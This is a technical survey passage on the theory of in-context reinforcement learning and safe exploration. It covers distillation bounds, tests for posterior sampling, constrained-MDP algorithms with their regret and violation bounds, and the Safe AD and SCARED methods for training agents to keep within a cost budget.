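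Trained models do far better than the theorem guarantees. Lin and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 LinUCB histories of 200 steps each, from bandits with ten arms and five features. On new bandits, its regret was comparable to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. With a five-armed bandit and an ordinary UCB teacher, the transformer's regret curve coincided with the teacher's. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing what the error depends on. Halving the statistical part of the error takes four times as many histories, and no amount of data removes the part due to $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$. For example, a student with a short context cannot match a teacher whose choices depend on steps too old to fit in that context.

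### Why a student is no better than its teacher

The distribution ratio compares the probabilities that the two algorithms give to the same actions:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\alpha(a_t \mid s_t, H_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t, H_t)}\right]$$

The expectation is over tasks drawn from $\Lambda$ and histories generated by $\alpha$. In algorithm distillation, the teacher both collects the data and provides the labels, so the numerator and denominator are equal at every step and $\mathcal{R} = 1$.

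The ratio can become very large when a different algorithm collects the data. If $\beta$ picks among five moves at random and $\alpha$ always makes one definite choice, each step contributes a factor of 5, so the ratio is about 95 trillion after one 20-step episode. Mixing in some of the expert's own histories prevents this. If one history in ten comes from $\alpha$, the ratio is at most 10, and the error grows by a factor of about three.

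Lin and colleagues tested this on five-armed bandits with mixtures of random and Thompson-sampling data. Regret rose as the share of Thompson sampling fell, as the theory predicts. But even a model trained on purely random data imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 steps.

A ratio of 1 means that distillation copies the teacher efficiently, however good or bad the teacher is. The theorem bounds the difference between student and teacher in both directions. If a teacher never learns to find the goal in more than three rooms out of ten, a student that copies it perfectly has the same success rate, and more histories only make the copy more exact. Lin and colleagues point out that such imitation can at best match the expert, and that a model would have to train on its own interactions to surpass the expert.

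The theorem in this form does not cover the student of Laskin and colleagues, which learned faster than its A3C teacher after they had kept only every tenth episode, so the two results do not conflict. Thinning the data changes what the student imitates. For the ratio to be 1, the recorded history must contain everything the teacher used to choose its actions, but in a thinned record, the policy in each episode reflects nine earlier episodes that are missing. The same problem arises if the teacher also learns from parallel copies in the same room, since it may head for a goal that another copy found.

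### Posterior sampling as the hidden teacher

The expert that labels the training data for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) knows the environment, so it can give the optimal action. Averaging that action over all the environments that fit the context gives each action the probability that it is the best one, which is how Thompson sampling chooses. In the terms of Lin and colleagues, $\alpha$ is therefore Thompson sampling, even if a random policy collected the data.

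Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for whole episodes, which requires a change to the training. Posterior sampling uses the same imagined room for a whole episode, while ordinary DPT samples again at every step, so it might move east towards one imagined goal and then west towards another. The modified DPT also receives the states and actions from the current episode, and treats those actions as optimal. After going east, it continues as if the goal were in the east. Lee and colleagues describe the ordinary version as a convenient approximation, and the two versions are equivalent in bandits.

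The proof requires two main assumptions. First, the model's action probabilities must equal the true conditional probabilities of the pretraining distribution for every query state and context. Second, the algorithm that collected the contexts must have chosen its actions from the observed history alone. Under these assumptions, the modified DPT and posterior sampling generate each trajectory with the same probability.

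The regret bound of posterior sampling then applies to DPT. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$C\,m^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability at test time and its probability in pretraining. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same.

DPT has a theoretical advantage over algorithm distillation when the available data are poor. Lee and colleagues show that any two data-collecting algorithms that meet the second assumption and can produce the same contexts lead to the same ideal model. In one of their experiments, contexts came from a Thompson sampler that treated ten arms as unrelated, although two features determined all their rewards. DPT learned this hidden structure, and its regret was clearly lower than the sampler's and almost as low as that of LinUCB, which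 was given the features in advance. DPT could outperform the sampler because its labels, unlike those used in algorithm distillation, did not come from the sampler.

### Testing trained models for posterior sampling

The first assumption is the questionable one, and Chen and colleagues designed their bandit tests to check its consequences. One test uses the fact that a Bayesian with the right noise model needs only the number of pulls and the sum of the rewards for each arm. They altered contexts without changing those numbers, either by sorting the entries by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus new noise that sums to zero. They compared the model's action probabilities before and after the change, over 5,000 randomly drawn bandits at each context length from 25 to 500 steps.

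DPT showed a systematic difference in all 56 tests, whereas a posterior sampler would show none. The largest p-value was about 0.0002, and in the bandit with Gaussian rewards every p-value was below $10^{-100}$. In the order-insensitive version, replacing the rewards still changed the probabilities.

Their other test checks whether a model's estimates stay the same on average when it simulates the future. Suppose a Bayesian gives an arm a 40% chance of being the best. It may later revise this up or down, but if it simulates the future from its own beliefs, the revised estimates must average 40%. Otherwise it should have changed its estimate already. DPT cannot simulate the future because it does not predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories from Thompson sampling,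 which makes it closer to algorithm distillation. Each model generated 5,000 continuations from a fixed context. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80.

Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others. The replacement noise was uniform between $-1$ and $1$, roughly twice as spread out as the Gaussian noise in pretraining, so the altered contexts were unlike anything in the training data. Failure on them contradicts the assumption of Lee and colleagues, which covers every context, but not the theorem of Lin and colleagues, which guarantees closeness only on average over histories like those in pretraining. DPT′ may also be poorly suited to the second test. It predicts the reward of the best arm, whose mean averages 0.83 when the means of five arms are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whereas an arbitrary arm averages 0.5, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ would simulate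 futures with rewards that are too high.

GDPT does not have this flaw, so its failures are the most convincing evidence, though some of them are also the narrowest. In the Bernoulli bandit, where rewards are 0 or 1, the two tests it passed had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, and several others had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. With Gaussian rewards, it failed clearly.

With 5,000 samples, however, a tiny difference can produce a very small p-value. A safety argument depends on how large the difference is at each step and whether it affects dangerous actions.

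### From reward to cost

Lin and colleagues state their theorem for reward, but the switching step in their proof holds for any bounded function of the history, including total cost and an indicator that equals 1 if at least one episode went over budget. The following extension to cost is not in their paper.

Let teacher and student act in two copies of the same room. Suppose that, for every history, their action probabilities differ by at most $\rho$ in *total variation*, meaning that no set of actions is more than $\rho$ likelier under one than under the other. One can then link their random choices so that they pick different actions with probability at most $\rho$ at each step. Until the first disagreement, they have the same history and have hit the same obstacles. The chance of any disagreement within $T$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\rho)^T$, which gives

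$$P_{\text{student}}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{violation}) + 1-(1-\rho)^T$$

The argument does not require the student to observe its costs, because the obstacles are the same in both copies. For expected cost, add up the chance of an earlier or current disagreement over the steps of an episode, since each step costs at most 1. With 50 episodes of 30 steps, or 1,500 steps in all, the bounds are:

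| Difference per step, $\rho$ | Chance of disagreement by the end of episode 1 | By the end of episode 50 | Extra expected collisions in episode 1 | In episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 23 |
| 0.0000067 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

A difference of one in a thousand per step, though small, guarantees only that the chance of disagreement over the whole deployment is at most 0.78. To lower this bound to 0.01, the transformer and its teacher must differ by no more than about 0.0000067 per step. The theorem's statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of histories, so this improvement would take about 22,000 times as much data, even if the model class contained a perfect copy of the teacher.

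The bound is more useful at the start, when an agent knows least about the room. In the first episode, a student with $\rho = 0.001$ adds less than half a collision to the teacher's expected cost. By the fiftieth episode, the bound allows 23 extra collisions, which is far above any sensible budget. Such a student could still be safe, since two agents can take different routes and both avoid every obstacle. But the bound does not rule out that the student differs from the teacher only by stepping onto obstacles the teacher had learned to avoid.

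The training loss hardly discourages the student from occasionally stepping onto a known obstacle. If the teacher never does this and the student does it with probability 0.001, the average loss rises by about 0.001 at that step. An equally likely but harmless deviation, such as taking another route of the same length, raises the loss just as much. To limit how often the student steps onto known obstacles, a designer would have to measure its disagreement with the teacher separately in states next to them.

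The calculation also assumes a limit on the difference for each of the teacher's histories, but the theorem limits only the average over them. With an average of 0.001 per step, the best available bound is the sum over all 1,500 steps, which is 1.5 and therefore uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. The distinction hardly matters for the stricter target, because an average of 0.0000067 per step still sums to about 0.01.

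A transformer that perfectly copies its teacher algorithm also copies the teacher's constraint violations, so transferring the teacher's guarantees is useful for safety only if they bound those violations. Regret bounds for constrained problems do this. DPT implicitly copies posterior sampling, which samples an environment from the posterior and acts optimally for it. In a room with obstacles, it avoids the obstacles in the sampled room, which may differ from those in the real one, so low reward regret does not bound the number of real collisions.

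### What an average over tasks leaves out

Both theorems average over tasks, so they don't rule out disasters on rare tasks. If student and teacher disagree with probability 0.01 on average, the student may copy the teacher perfectly in 99 of 100 rooms and act quite differently in the last. An operator who deploys the student in one room needs to know whether it copies the teacher there.

The factor $C$ makes the regret bound of Lee and colleagues very loose for a single room. If the grid world's roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ rooms are equally likely in pretraining and the agent always faces the same one at test time, $C$ is about $2 \times 10^{22}$. If pretraining could never have produced the test room, no finite $C$ exists. Moeini and colleagues move the obstacles from the centre to the edge in their tests, which can make $C$ very large or infinite.

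Most work on ICRL assumes, usually without saying so, that this problem does not arise. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), who train in-context learners on preferences instead of rewards in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, do state in a footnote that test tasks follow the training distribution. Experiments outside that distribution give mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that DPT coped with levels of reward noise not seen in pretraining. Lin and colleagues found in early experiments that their models generalised poorly when the reward distribution shifted or when a run lasted longer than those in training. Poor generalisation to longer runs is a particular concern for safety, because an operator can cause it just by leaving the agent running.

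The argument also does not show that pretraining finds the constructed weights. Those weights reproduce the teacher on practically every history, including unusual ones, though the Thompson-sampling construction allows a small probability of failure. Pretraining only rewards agreement on the histories in the data, and many other weights agree with the teacher equally well there. The theorem also assumes that training finds the maximum-likelihood model, which gradient descent on a large network does not guarantee. RL², although trained on reward, similarly failed to find the Gittins rule.

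## Choosing between optimistic and pessimistic exploration

If a distilled student is at best about as safe as its teacher, the designer should look for a teacher that is safe while it learns. Constrained reinforcement learning theory offers several candidates with proofs. They differ mainly in whether they assign the lowest or the highest plausible cost to actions they have hardly tried. This choice determines how much damage they do and how fast they learn.

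### Confidence bounds in two directions

These algorithms count how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and record the average reward $\hat r$ and the average cost $\hat c$ that it observed. The true means probably lie within some radius $\beta$ of these averages. For values between 0 and 1 and $n$ trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the largest chance that the true mean lies outside the interval. Halving the radius takes four times as many trials.

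An algorithm designed for low regret plans with $\hat r + \beta$, the highest plausible reward, so, like LinUCB, it favours actions with few trials. When the agent takes one of these actions, either the reward is high or the estimate drops and the agent tries others. An agent that used $\hat r$ alone could abandon a good action after one unlucky trial and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

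An optimistic agent plans with a cost of $\hat c - \beta$, and a pessimistic agent plans with $\hat c + \beta$. The optimistic agent treats an untried action as having no cost, so it takes the action and learns the cost by incurring it. The pessimistic agent assumes the same action has the highest possible cost and avoids it. Since only trials can shrink $\beta$, the pessimistic agent needs some safe way to collect them.

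### Certifying a single action

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in every round, and its expected cost per round must not exceed 0.1. One action has zero cost. The other gives more reward and has an unknown mean cost between 0 and 1. Its true mean cost is 0.02, well within the limit.

A pessimist will use the second action freely once its upper bound is at most 0.1. If the observed mean is 0.02, the confidence interval's radius must shrink to 0.08, which takes about 289 trials at 95% confidence with the two-sided Hoeffding inequality. Only the upper end of the interval matters here, so the one-sided version is enough, and it needs 235 trials. If each trial's cost is either 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation needs only 50 trials, one of them with a cost of 1.

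The agent can collect the 289 trials safely in about 2,890 rounds by choosing the second action with probability 0.1. Even if that action cost 1 every time, the expected cost per round would be 0.1. If the agent raised the probability to $0.1/U$ as the upper bound $U$ fell, it would finish in about 505 rounds, provided the observed mean stayed at 0.02. However, this schedule relies on the bound after every trial, and the chance that at least one of several hundred bounds fails can be well above 5%. Dividing the 5% among all the checks widens each interval, so the agent needs 812 trials, which take about 1,400 rounds.

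A rule against any step that incurs a cost forbids even the cautious schedule, because the agent can never be sure that the next trial will incur none. The limit on expected cost allows learning because it permits a small amount of expected cost from trials.

An optimist takes the second action from the start. This does no harm in the example, but if the true mean exceeded the limit by $g$, an agent that must commit to one action per round would continue until its lower bound passed 0.1. This would take about $1.84/g^2$ trials, with a total excess over the limit of about $1.84/g$. Slightly unsafe actions therefore do more damage in total, because they take longer to recognise. With a true mean of 0.5, the agent stops after 12 trials with an excess of 4.8. With a mean of 0.12, it needs about 4,600 trials and the excess reaches 92.

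Over $K$ rounds, the worst gap for the optimist is about $1.36/\sqrt K$, which gives a total excess of about $1.36\sqrt K$. For 10,000 rounds that is 136, or 0.014 per round. This growth is *sublinear*, meaning that the total keeps rising but the average per round falls towards zero. The same calculation, applied to reward, explains why so many regret bounds contain $\sqrt K$.

### Violations that shrink on average

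Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, extended optimism about both reward and cost to whole CMDPs. Their algorithm, OptCMDP, puts confidence intervals around the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. In each episode, it uses linear programming to find the best policy that would stay within budget if every uncertain quantity had its most favourable plausible value. The regret proof relies on the truly optimal policy being among the candidates in every episode, which holds with high probability. The algorithm assumes only that some policy satisfies the constraint.

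Its regret and its cumulative violation are both at most of order

$$\sqrt{S\,\mathcal{N}\,m^4 K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states and $K$ episodes of $m$ steps, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of transitions that can occur. Cheap episodes cannot offset expensive ones in this bound, although it uses the expected cost of each episode's policy rather than the realised cost. In the grid world, 81 cells with five moves each give $\mathcal{N} = 405$, so the bound is about $72{,}000\sqrt K$ without constants and logarithms. With a budget of 5, a 20-step episode can exceed it by at most 15. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until the agent has run about 23 million episodes, while a deployment may last fifty.

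Linear programs take a lot of computation to solve in large problems, so Efroni and colleagues also analysed two algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier instead. They could bound the violation for these algorithms only by letting episodes that stay within the constraint cancel out episodes that violate it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that this weakness matters in practice. When the multiplier rises, the policy becomes overly cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the policy violates the constraint again. In the paper's simulation of a small CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, where high reward tended to conflict with the constraint, the older algorithm kept oscillating and violating the constraint even though its average error shrank.

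Müller and colleagues damped the oscillations by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, one that favours randomness in the policy and one that penalises a large multiplier. They proved that regret and violation, measured without cancellation, then grow no faster than $K^{0.93}$. This was the first such result for an efficient algorithm of this type, but the rate is slow, since halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a rate of $\sqrt K$. In their simulations, where they chose the settings by experiment, the algorithm did better than the bound implies.

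Later that year, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, achieved $\sqrt K$ without cancellation. Their multiplier is zero while the current policy appears to be within budget under optimistic cost estimates, and $(m+1)/\rho$ otherwise. The designer must supply $\rho$, the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the budget. In the grid world, staying put uses none of the budget of 5, so $\rho = 5$ and the penalty for a collision is $21/5 = 4.2$. The goal is worth only 1, so a policy gains nothing by exceeding the budget to reach it.

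None of these algorithms is safe in every episode. Müller and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in an unknown CMDP unless the agent starts with further knowledge, because it has to try an action at least once to learn that the action is unsafe.

### Zero violation from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) supplies that knowledge as a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the budget $\delta$. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It runs the known policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\delta$. From then on, it follows whichever policy has the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget.

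With high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, and the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{m^3}{\delta - c^0}\sqrt{S^3 A K}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The margin $\delta - c^0$ pays for exploration, just as the limit of 0.1 paid for one trial in ten. If the known policy used up the entire budget, the agent would have nothing left to spend on unfamiliar actions, and the bound becomes infinite.

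In the grid world, the agent can use staying put as its safe policy, with $c^0 = 0$. But OptPess-LP adds a large safety margin to the estimated cost of each step, to cover errors in the estimated transitions. The margin is a confidence radius multiplied by $1 + mS$, which is 1,621 here. With a budget of 5, 95% confidence and a planned run of ten billion episodes, the agent would stand still for about the first seven billion episodes.

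The proof's constants are therefore far too cautious for this problem, and experiments also suggest this. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm is equally pessimistic about cost, but it combines the reward bonus with optimism about the transitions. It keeps the guarantee of zero violation and improves the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and it learned faster in their simulations.

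Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases in which the designer knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It estimates costs optimistically and tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but this total lets cautious later episodes offset early ones that exceeded the budget.

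The table gives the growth in $K$ only, up to logarithmic factors:

| Algorithm | View of cost | Assumption about safe policies | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Optimistic | One exists within budget | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, no cancellation |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrange multiplier | Optimistic | One exists strictly within budget | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, with cancellation |
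| Müller and colleagues | Optimistic | One exists strictly within budget | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$, no cancellation |
| Stradi and colleagues | Optimistic | The largest margin is known | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$, no cancellation |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | Optimistic, with a tightened budget | The cost of one is known | $\sqrt K$ | Constant, with cancellation |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | Pessimistic | One is known, with its cost | $\sqrt K$ | 0 |
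| Bura and colleagues | Pessimistic | One is known, with its cost | $\sqrt K$ | 0 |

"Zero violation" here refers to expected cost, so even the last two algorithms allow the coin-toss policy that hits ten obstacles in half of all runs.

### Expanding the set of safe policies

The algorithms so far treat each state-action pair separately, so trials of one action reveal nothing about the cost of another. Safe-set expansion adds the assumption that similar choices have similar costs. Suppose a robot's expected cost rises by at most 0.04 for each extra km/h, and the cost limit is 0.1. If trials have lowered the upper bound on the cost at 5 km/h to 0.02, every speed up to 7 km/h is safe. The robot can then drive at 7 km/h, and if the upper bound at that speed falls to 0.06, the safe range extends to 8 km/h.

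SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this principle to tune parameters. Turchetta and colleagues extended it to MDPs in 2016, where an agent also has to consider which states it can reach safely. The method depends on costs varying smoothly, but in the grid world, knowing that a cell is free doesn't show whether its neighbour is. The method can also prevent an agent from reaching the best option. If 20 km/h were safe but 12 km/h were not, a robot that extended its speed range step by step would never get to 20.

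An agent that seeks only reward may also stop expanding its safe set too early, because the trials that would enlarge it may earn little. Many methods therefore explore first, without regard to reward, and pursue the task afterwards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that this allows arbitrarily poor performance during the first phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores and pursues the task at the same time. It starts from a *policy prior*, a cautious policy trained on old data or in an imperfect simulator.

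Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost-to-go if the prior takes over after this action. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2, it takes the action if the estimate is 2.5 but not if it is 3.5.

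Between episodes, SOOPER trains its policy in a simulation built from a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would have to step in, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the remaining reward the prior would earn. This teaches the policy to avoid such interventions where it can safely do better. To encourage exploration, the agent also receives a bonus for entering situations where the model is uncertain. Better data reduce the pessimism, which expands the safe set.

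Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost within budget in every episode and has sublinear cumulative regret. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known bounds, Gaussian noise, a model whose uncertainty estimates contain the true dynamics, and a prior policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout. They also trained it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it earned about twice the reward of its prior and satisfied the constraint during training.

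*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that handles uncertainty by drawing many models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. It allows only policies whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened budget in every sampled model. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the true dynamics, in which case the policy is also safe in reality. SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations where the dynamics are still uncertain, and exploration ends when no safe policy can do so.

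They prove that every episode satisfies the constraint on expected cost with high probability, and that exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as the best policy connected to the initial safe set by a continuous path of safe policies. So the unreachable 20 km/h remains a problem. The number of samples the proof needs also grows exponentially with the state's dimension. For a 45-dimensional state with a model error bound of 1, the formula requires at least 18 billion samples for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the sample bound can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

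Their simulations show why the spread of the models matters. On two standard control tasks, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode, while a variant that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both tasks. In three runs on a race car, SBSRL stayed within the constraint, while the variant that relied on an average estimate had higher costs during training.

The car experiments are encouraging, but they come from two overlapping groups of authors, and both systems used ensembles of neural networks. Disagreement among the networks is a practical measure of uncertainty, but it is not guaranteed to cover the truth, which the theorems require. For an in-context learner, the initial safe policy may be the greater difficulty. Both methods need such a policy for the environment the agent is about to enter, but an operator may use ICRL precisely because that environment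 is new.

### What survives distillation

All these algorithms compute their uncertainty explicitly. In an unfamiliar state the count is zero and the radius is large, so a pessimistic algorithm acts cautiously. Algorithm distillation discards the radius, along with any critic the teacher used, and records only the resulting actions. The student may learn to compute something similar, as the hand-built LinUCB transformer does. But an operator cannot read the student's uncertainty directly, and the training loss does not make the student more cautious on an unfamiliar task.

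The cautious agent from the two-action example could serve as the teacher. It takes the second action one time in ten until it has certified the action as safe with 289 trials, and every time after that. If the second action is safe in all the training tasks, the teacher always switches after roughly 2,890 rounds, so a student can predict the switch from the length of the history and ignore the costs. In a new task where the second action has a cost of 0.5, that student would switch anyway and incur a cost of five times the limit in every round from then on. To rule out this shortcut, the designer has to include training tasks in which the action's cost exceeds the limit and the teacher never switches.

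The student's context must also be long enough to hold the evidence. During the cautious phase, a window of 500 rounds contains about 50 trials, which give a Hoeffding radius of 0.19, so the window never contains the evidence that led the teacher to switch.

Thinning the data helped Laskin and colleagues' student learn faster than its teacher, which is a gain for a reward-seeking algorithm. It could be dangerous for a pessimistic one, whose guarantee depends partly on learning slowly. If the designer keeps only every tenth round, the teacher appears to switch after about 29 trials, when the upper bound is still 0.27, nearly three times the limit. A student that copies this pattern would learn to trust an action on a tenth of the necessary evidence.

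A student trained on an optimistic teacher's histories learns to exceed the safety budget early, but also learns how to recover. A pessimistic teacher rarely exceeds the budget, so its student sees few examples of what to do afterwards. If that student makes a mistake, its context no longer resembles the training data, and its next actions may be worse. Adding training histories that begin with a mistake might help, if the designer can produce them in a simulator.

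The student also doesn't receive the known safe policy as a separate component. OptPess-LP is given one for each task, but its student sees only the teacher's behavior and must choose its first actions with an empty context. If staying put is safe in every training room, the student can learn to begin by staying put. It will probably do the same in an environment where standing still is dangerous, such as a road.

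The teachers' bounds are proven, and the transfer bound extends them only to students that stay close to their teachers. The failures described here are inferred from the behavior that the training loss favors, and experiments are needed to measure how often they occur.

No one appears to have distilled a provably safe explorer. Kwon and colleagues come closest, using a budget-aware teacher. One obstacle is generating the training histories. A student can learn little from a teacher that stands still for seven billion episodes, and faster teachers such as SOOPER need a safe prior and a complete training run for every task in the pretraining set.

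## Training a policy to keep within a cost budget on new tasks

Researchers have had no provably safe teacher to distil, so they have tried two ways of training in-context agents to respect a budget and measured how well the agents do. Safe AD applies algorithm distillation to a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, so the student learns caution from recorded examples. SCARED lets the agent practise on many simulated tasks and penalises it for exceeding the budget. Moeini and colleagues presented both methods in one paper, using Safe AD as a baseline for SCARED.

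### Distilling a constrained learner

The teacher in Safe AD is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO to enforce a set cost limit. Its early episodes tend to have high costs and its later ones low costs. The student imitates the teacher's learning histories, as in ordinary algorithm distillation, but its context also includes the cost of every step.

The student also receives two control inputs, one for return and one for cost. A model with a similar design is the constrained decision transformer, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained on a fixed dataset and then adjusted to different cost limits at deployment. Safe AD uses it as its backbone. The loss for one action is

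$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t, H_t, G_t, G^c_t\big)$$

where $G_t$ and $G^c_t$ are the reward and the cost still to come in the recorded episode. In training, the designer can read both off the finished episode. At deployment, nobody knows them yet, so the operator enters a desired return and a budget instead.

This substitution changes the meaning of the cost input from the cost incurred over the rest of the episode (the cost-to-go) in training to the remaining budget at deployment. A student that has learned what episodes with a cost of 5 look like may therefore aim for a cost of 5 instead of treating 5 as an upper limit. A large budget may also lead the student to imitate the teacher's early, low-reward behavior, because the high-cost episodes in a PPO-Lagrangian history are mostly the early ones.

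For SafeDarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues ran the teacher with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, and recorded 50,000 steps of learning for each limit. Episodes last at most 30 steps, so each history covers more than 1,600 episodes, but the student's context holds only 100 steps, a little over three full episodes. They therefore subsampled the histories and relied on the return input to indicate the stage of learning. For the simulated robots, they recorded 2 to 5 million steps, always with a limit of zero. Those histories run from high-cost exploration to almost cost-free behaviour, but they include no examples of a teacher incurring cost that its limit allowed.

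### A penalty for episodes over budget

SCARED is a form of reinforcement pretraining built on AMAGO. It addresses the per-episode constraint, which sets a budget of $\delta$ for each of $K$ episodes. The standard Lagrangian method would give each episode its own multiplier. Moeini and colleagues reject this because the designer would have to fix the number of episodes before training. If some training runs were shorter, the multipliers for late episodes would also get fewer updates, which destabilises training. All the constraints concern the same cost and the same budget, so there is also little reason to give them different multipliers.

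A single multiplier on the total cost would be too crude, however. Take the agent from the earlier example, with a budget of 5 and an expected cost of 14 in the first episode and 4 in each of the next nine. The first episode is 9 over budget and the others are 9 under it in total, so the penalty would be zero. SCARED avoids this by counting only the excess. With $g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k] - \delta$ for the excess in episode $k$ and $J(\pi)$ for the expected return summed over all episodes, its objective is

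$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} [g_k(\pi)]_+$$

The agent in the example now pays a penalty of $9\lambda$, all of it for the first episode. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi_{t+1})\big]_+$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. Only the worst episode affects the update to the multiplier. In the example, $\lambda$ rises by $9\eta$ even though nine episodes out of ten are under budget, and it keeps rising until the first episode is also within budget. This rule suits an in-context learner, whose worst episode is usually its first.

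The training code approximates these updates as follows:

1. Draw a training task and a budget. Run the agent for 50 episodes and keep the context between them. The agent receives its remaining budget as an input (the paper calls this cost-to-go), which starts at the full budget in every episode and falls with each cost.
2. Train two critics on the stored histories, one to predict future reward and one to predict future cost.
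3. Train the actor to pick actions with a high predicted reward. For episodes that went over budget, also subtract $\lambda$ times the predicted cost.
4. In each history, find the most expensive episode, subtract the budget from its cost, and move $\lambda$ in proportion to the result.

(The pseudocode lists $\delta$ as a fixed input and samples the agent's budget separately. Presumably the two are meant to be the same number, since otherwise the actor would have no reason to respond to its budget.)

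Like the penalty in the code, step 4 uses realised costs instead of the expected costs in the formula, which makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the number of collisions in each of 50 episodes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.6. The largest expected cost is then 1.6, but the worst of the 50 episodes will have about five collisions on average. With a budget of 5, the formula would lower the multiplier, while the code would leave it roughly unchanged.

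### Fixed points of the training updates

A policy $\bar\pi$ and a multiplier $\bar\lambda$ form a *fixed point* if the updates leave both unchanged, meaning that $\bar\pi$ maximises $L_\Sigma(\pi, \bar\lambda)$ and the multiplier update returns $\bar\lambda$ for every sufficiently small $\eta$. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy in every fixed point is feasible, meaning it stays within budget in every episode, and has the highest return of all feasible policies. They also prove the converse, that every optimal feasible policy forms a fixed point with some multiplier.

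The first half has a short proof. Let $s = \max_k g_k(\bar\pi)$ be the excess in the worst episode.

- *Feasible.* If $\bar\lambda > 0$, a small step leaves it unchanged only if $s = 0$. If $\bar\lambda = 0$, it stays at zero only if $s \le 0$. In both cases, no episode has an expected cost above the budget.
- *Optimal.* Let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy. Neither $\pi^*$ nor $\bar\pi$ pays a penalty, so for both of them $L_\Sigma$ equals $J$. Since $\bar\pi$ maximises $L_\Sigma$, its return is at least that of $\pi^*$. It can't be higher, because $\bar\pi$ is feasible and $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy.

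This half needs only that returns and expected costs are bounded and continuous in the policy and that an optimal feasible policy exists. The assumption of a zero duality gap enters in the second half. With it, there are optimal multipliers $\lambda^*_k$ for the separate constraints, and the proof shows that an optimal policy forms a fixed point when $\bar\lambda$ equals the largest of them. (The theorem claims the same for every larger multiplier too. This holds if the worst episode is exactly at the budget. If every episode is strictly below it, a positive multiplier would shrink, so only zero is a fixed point.)

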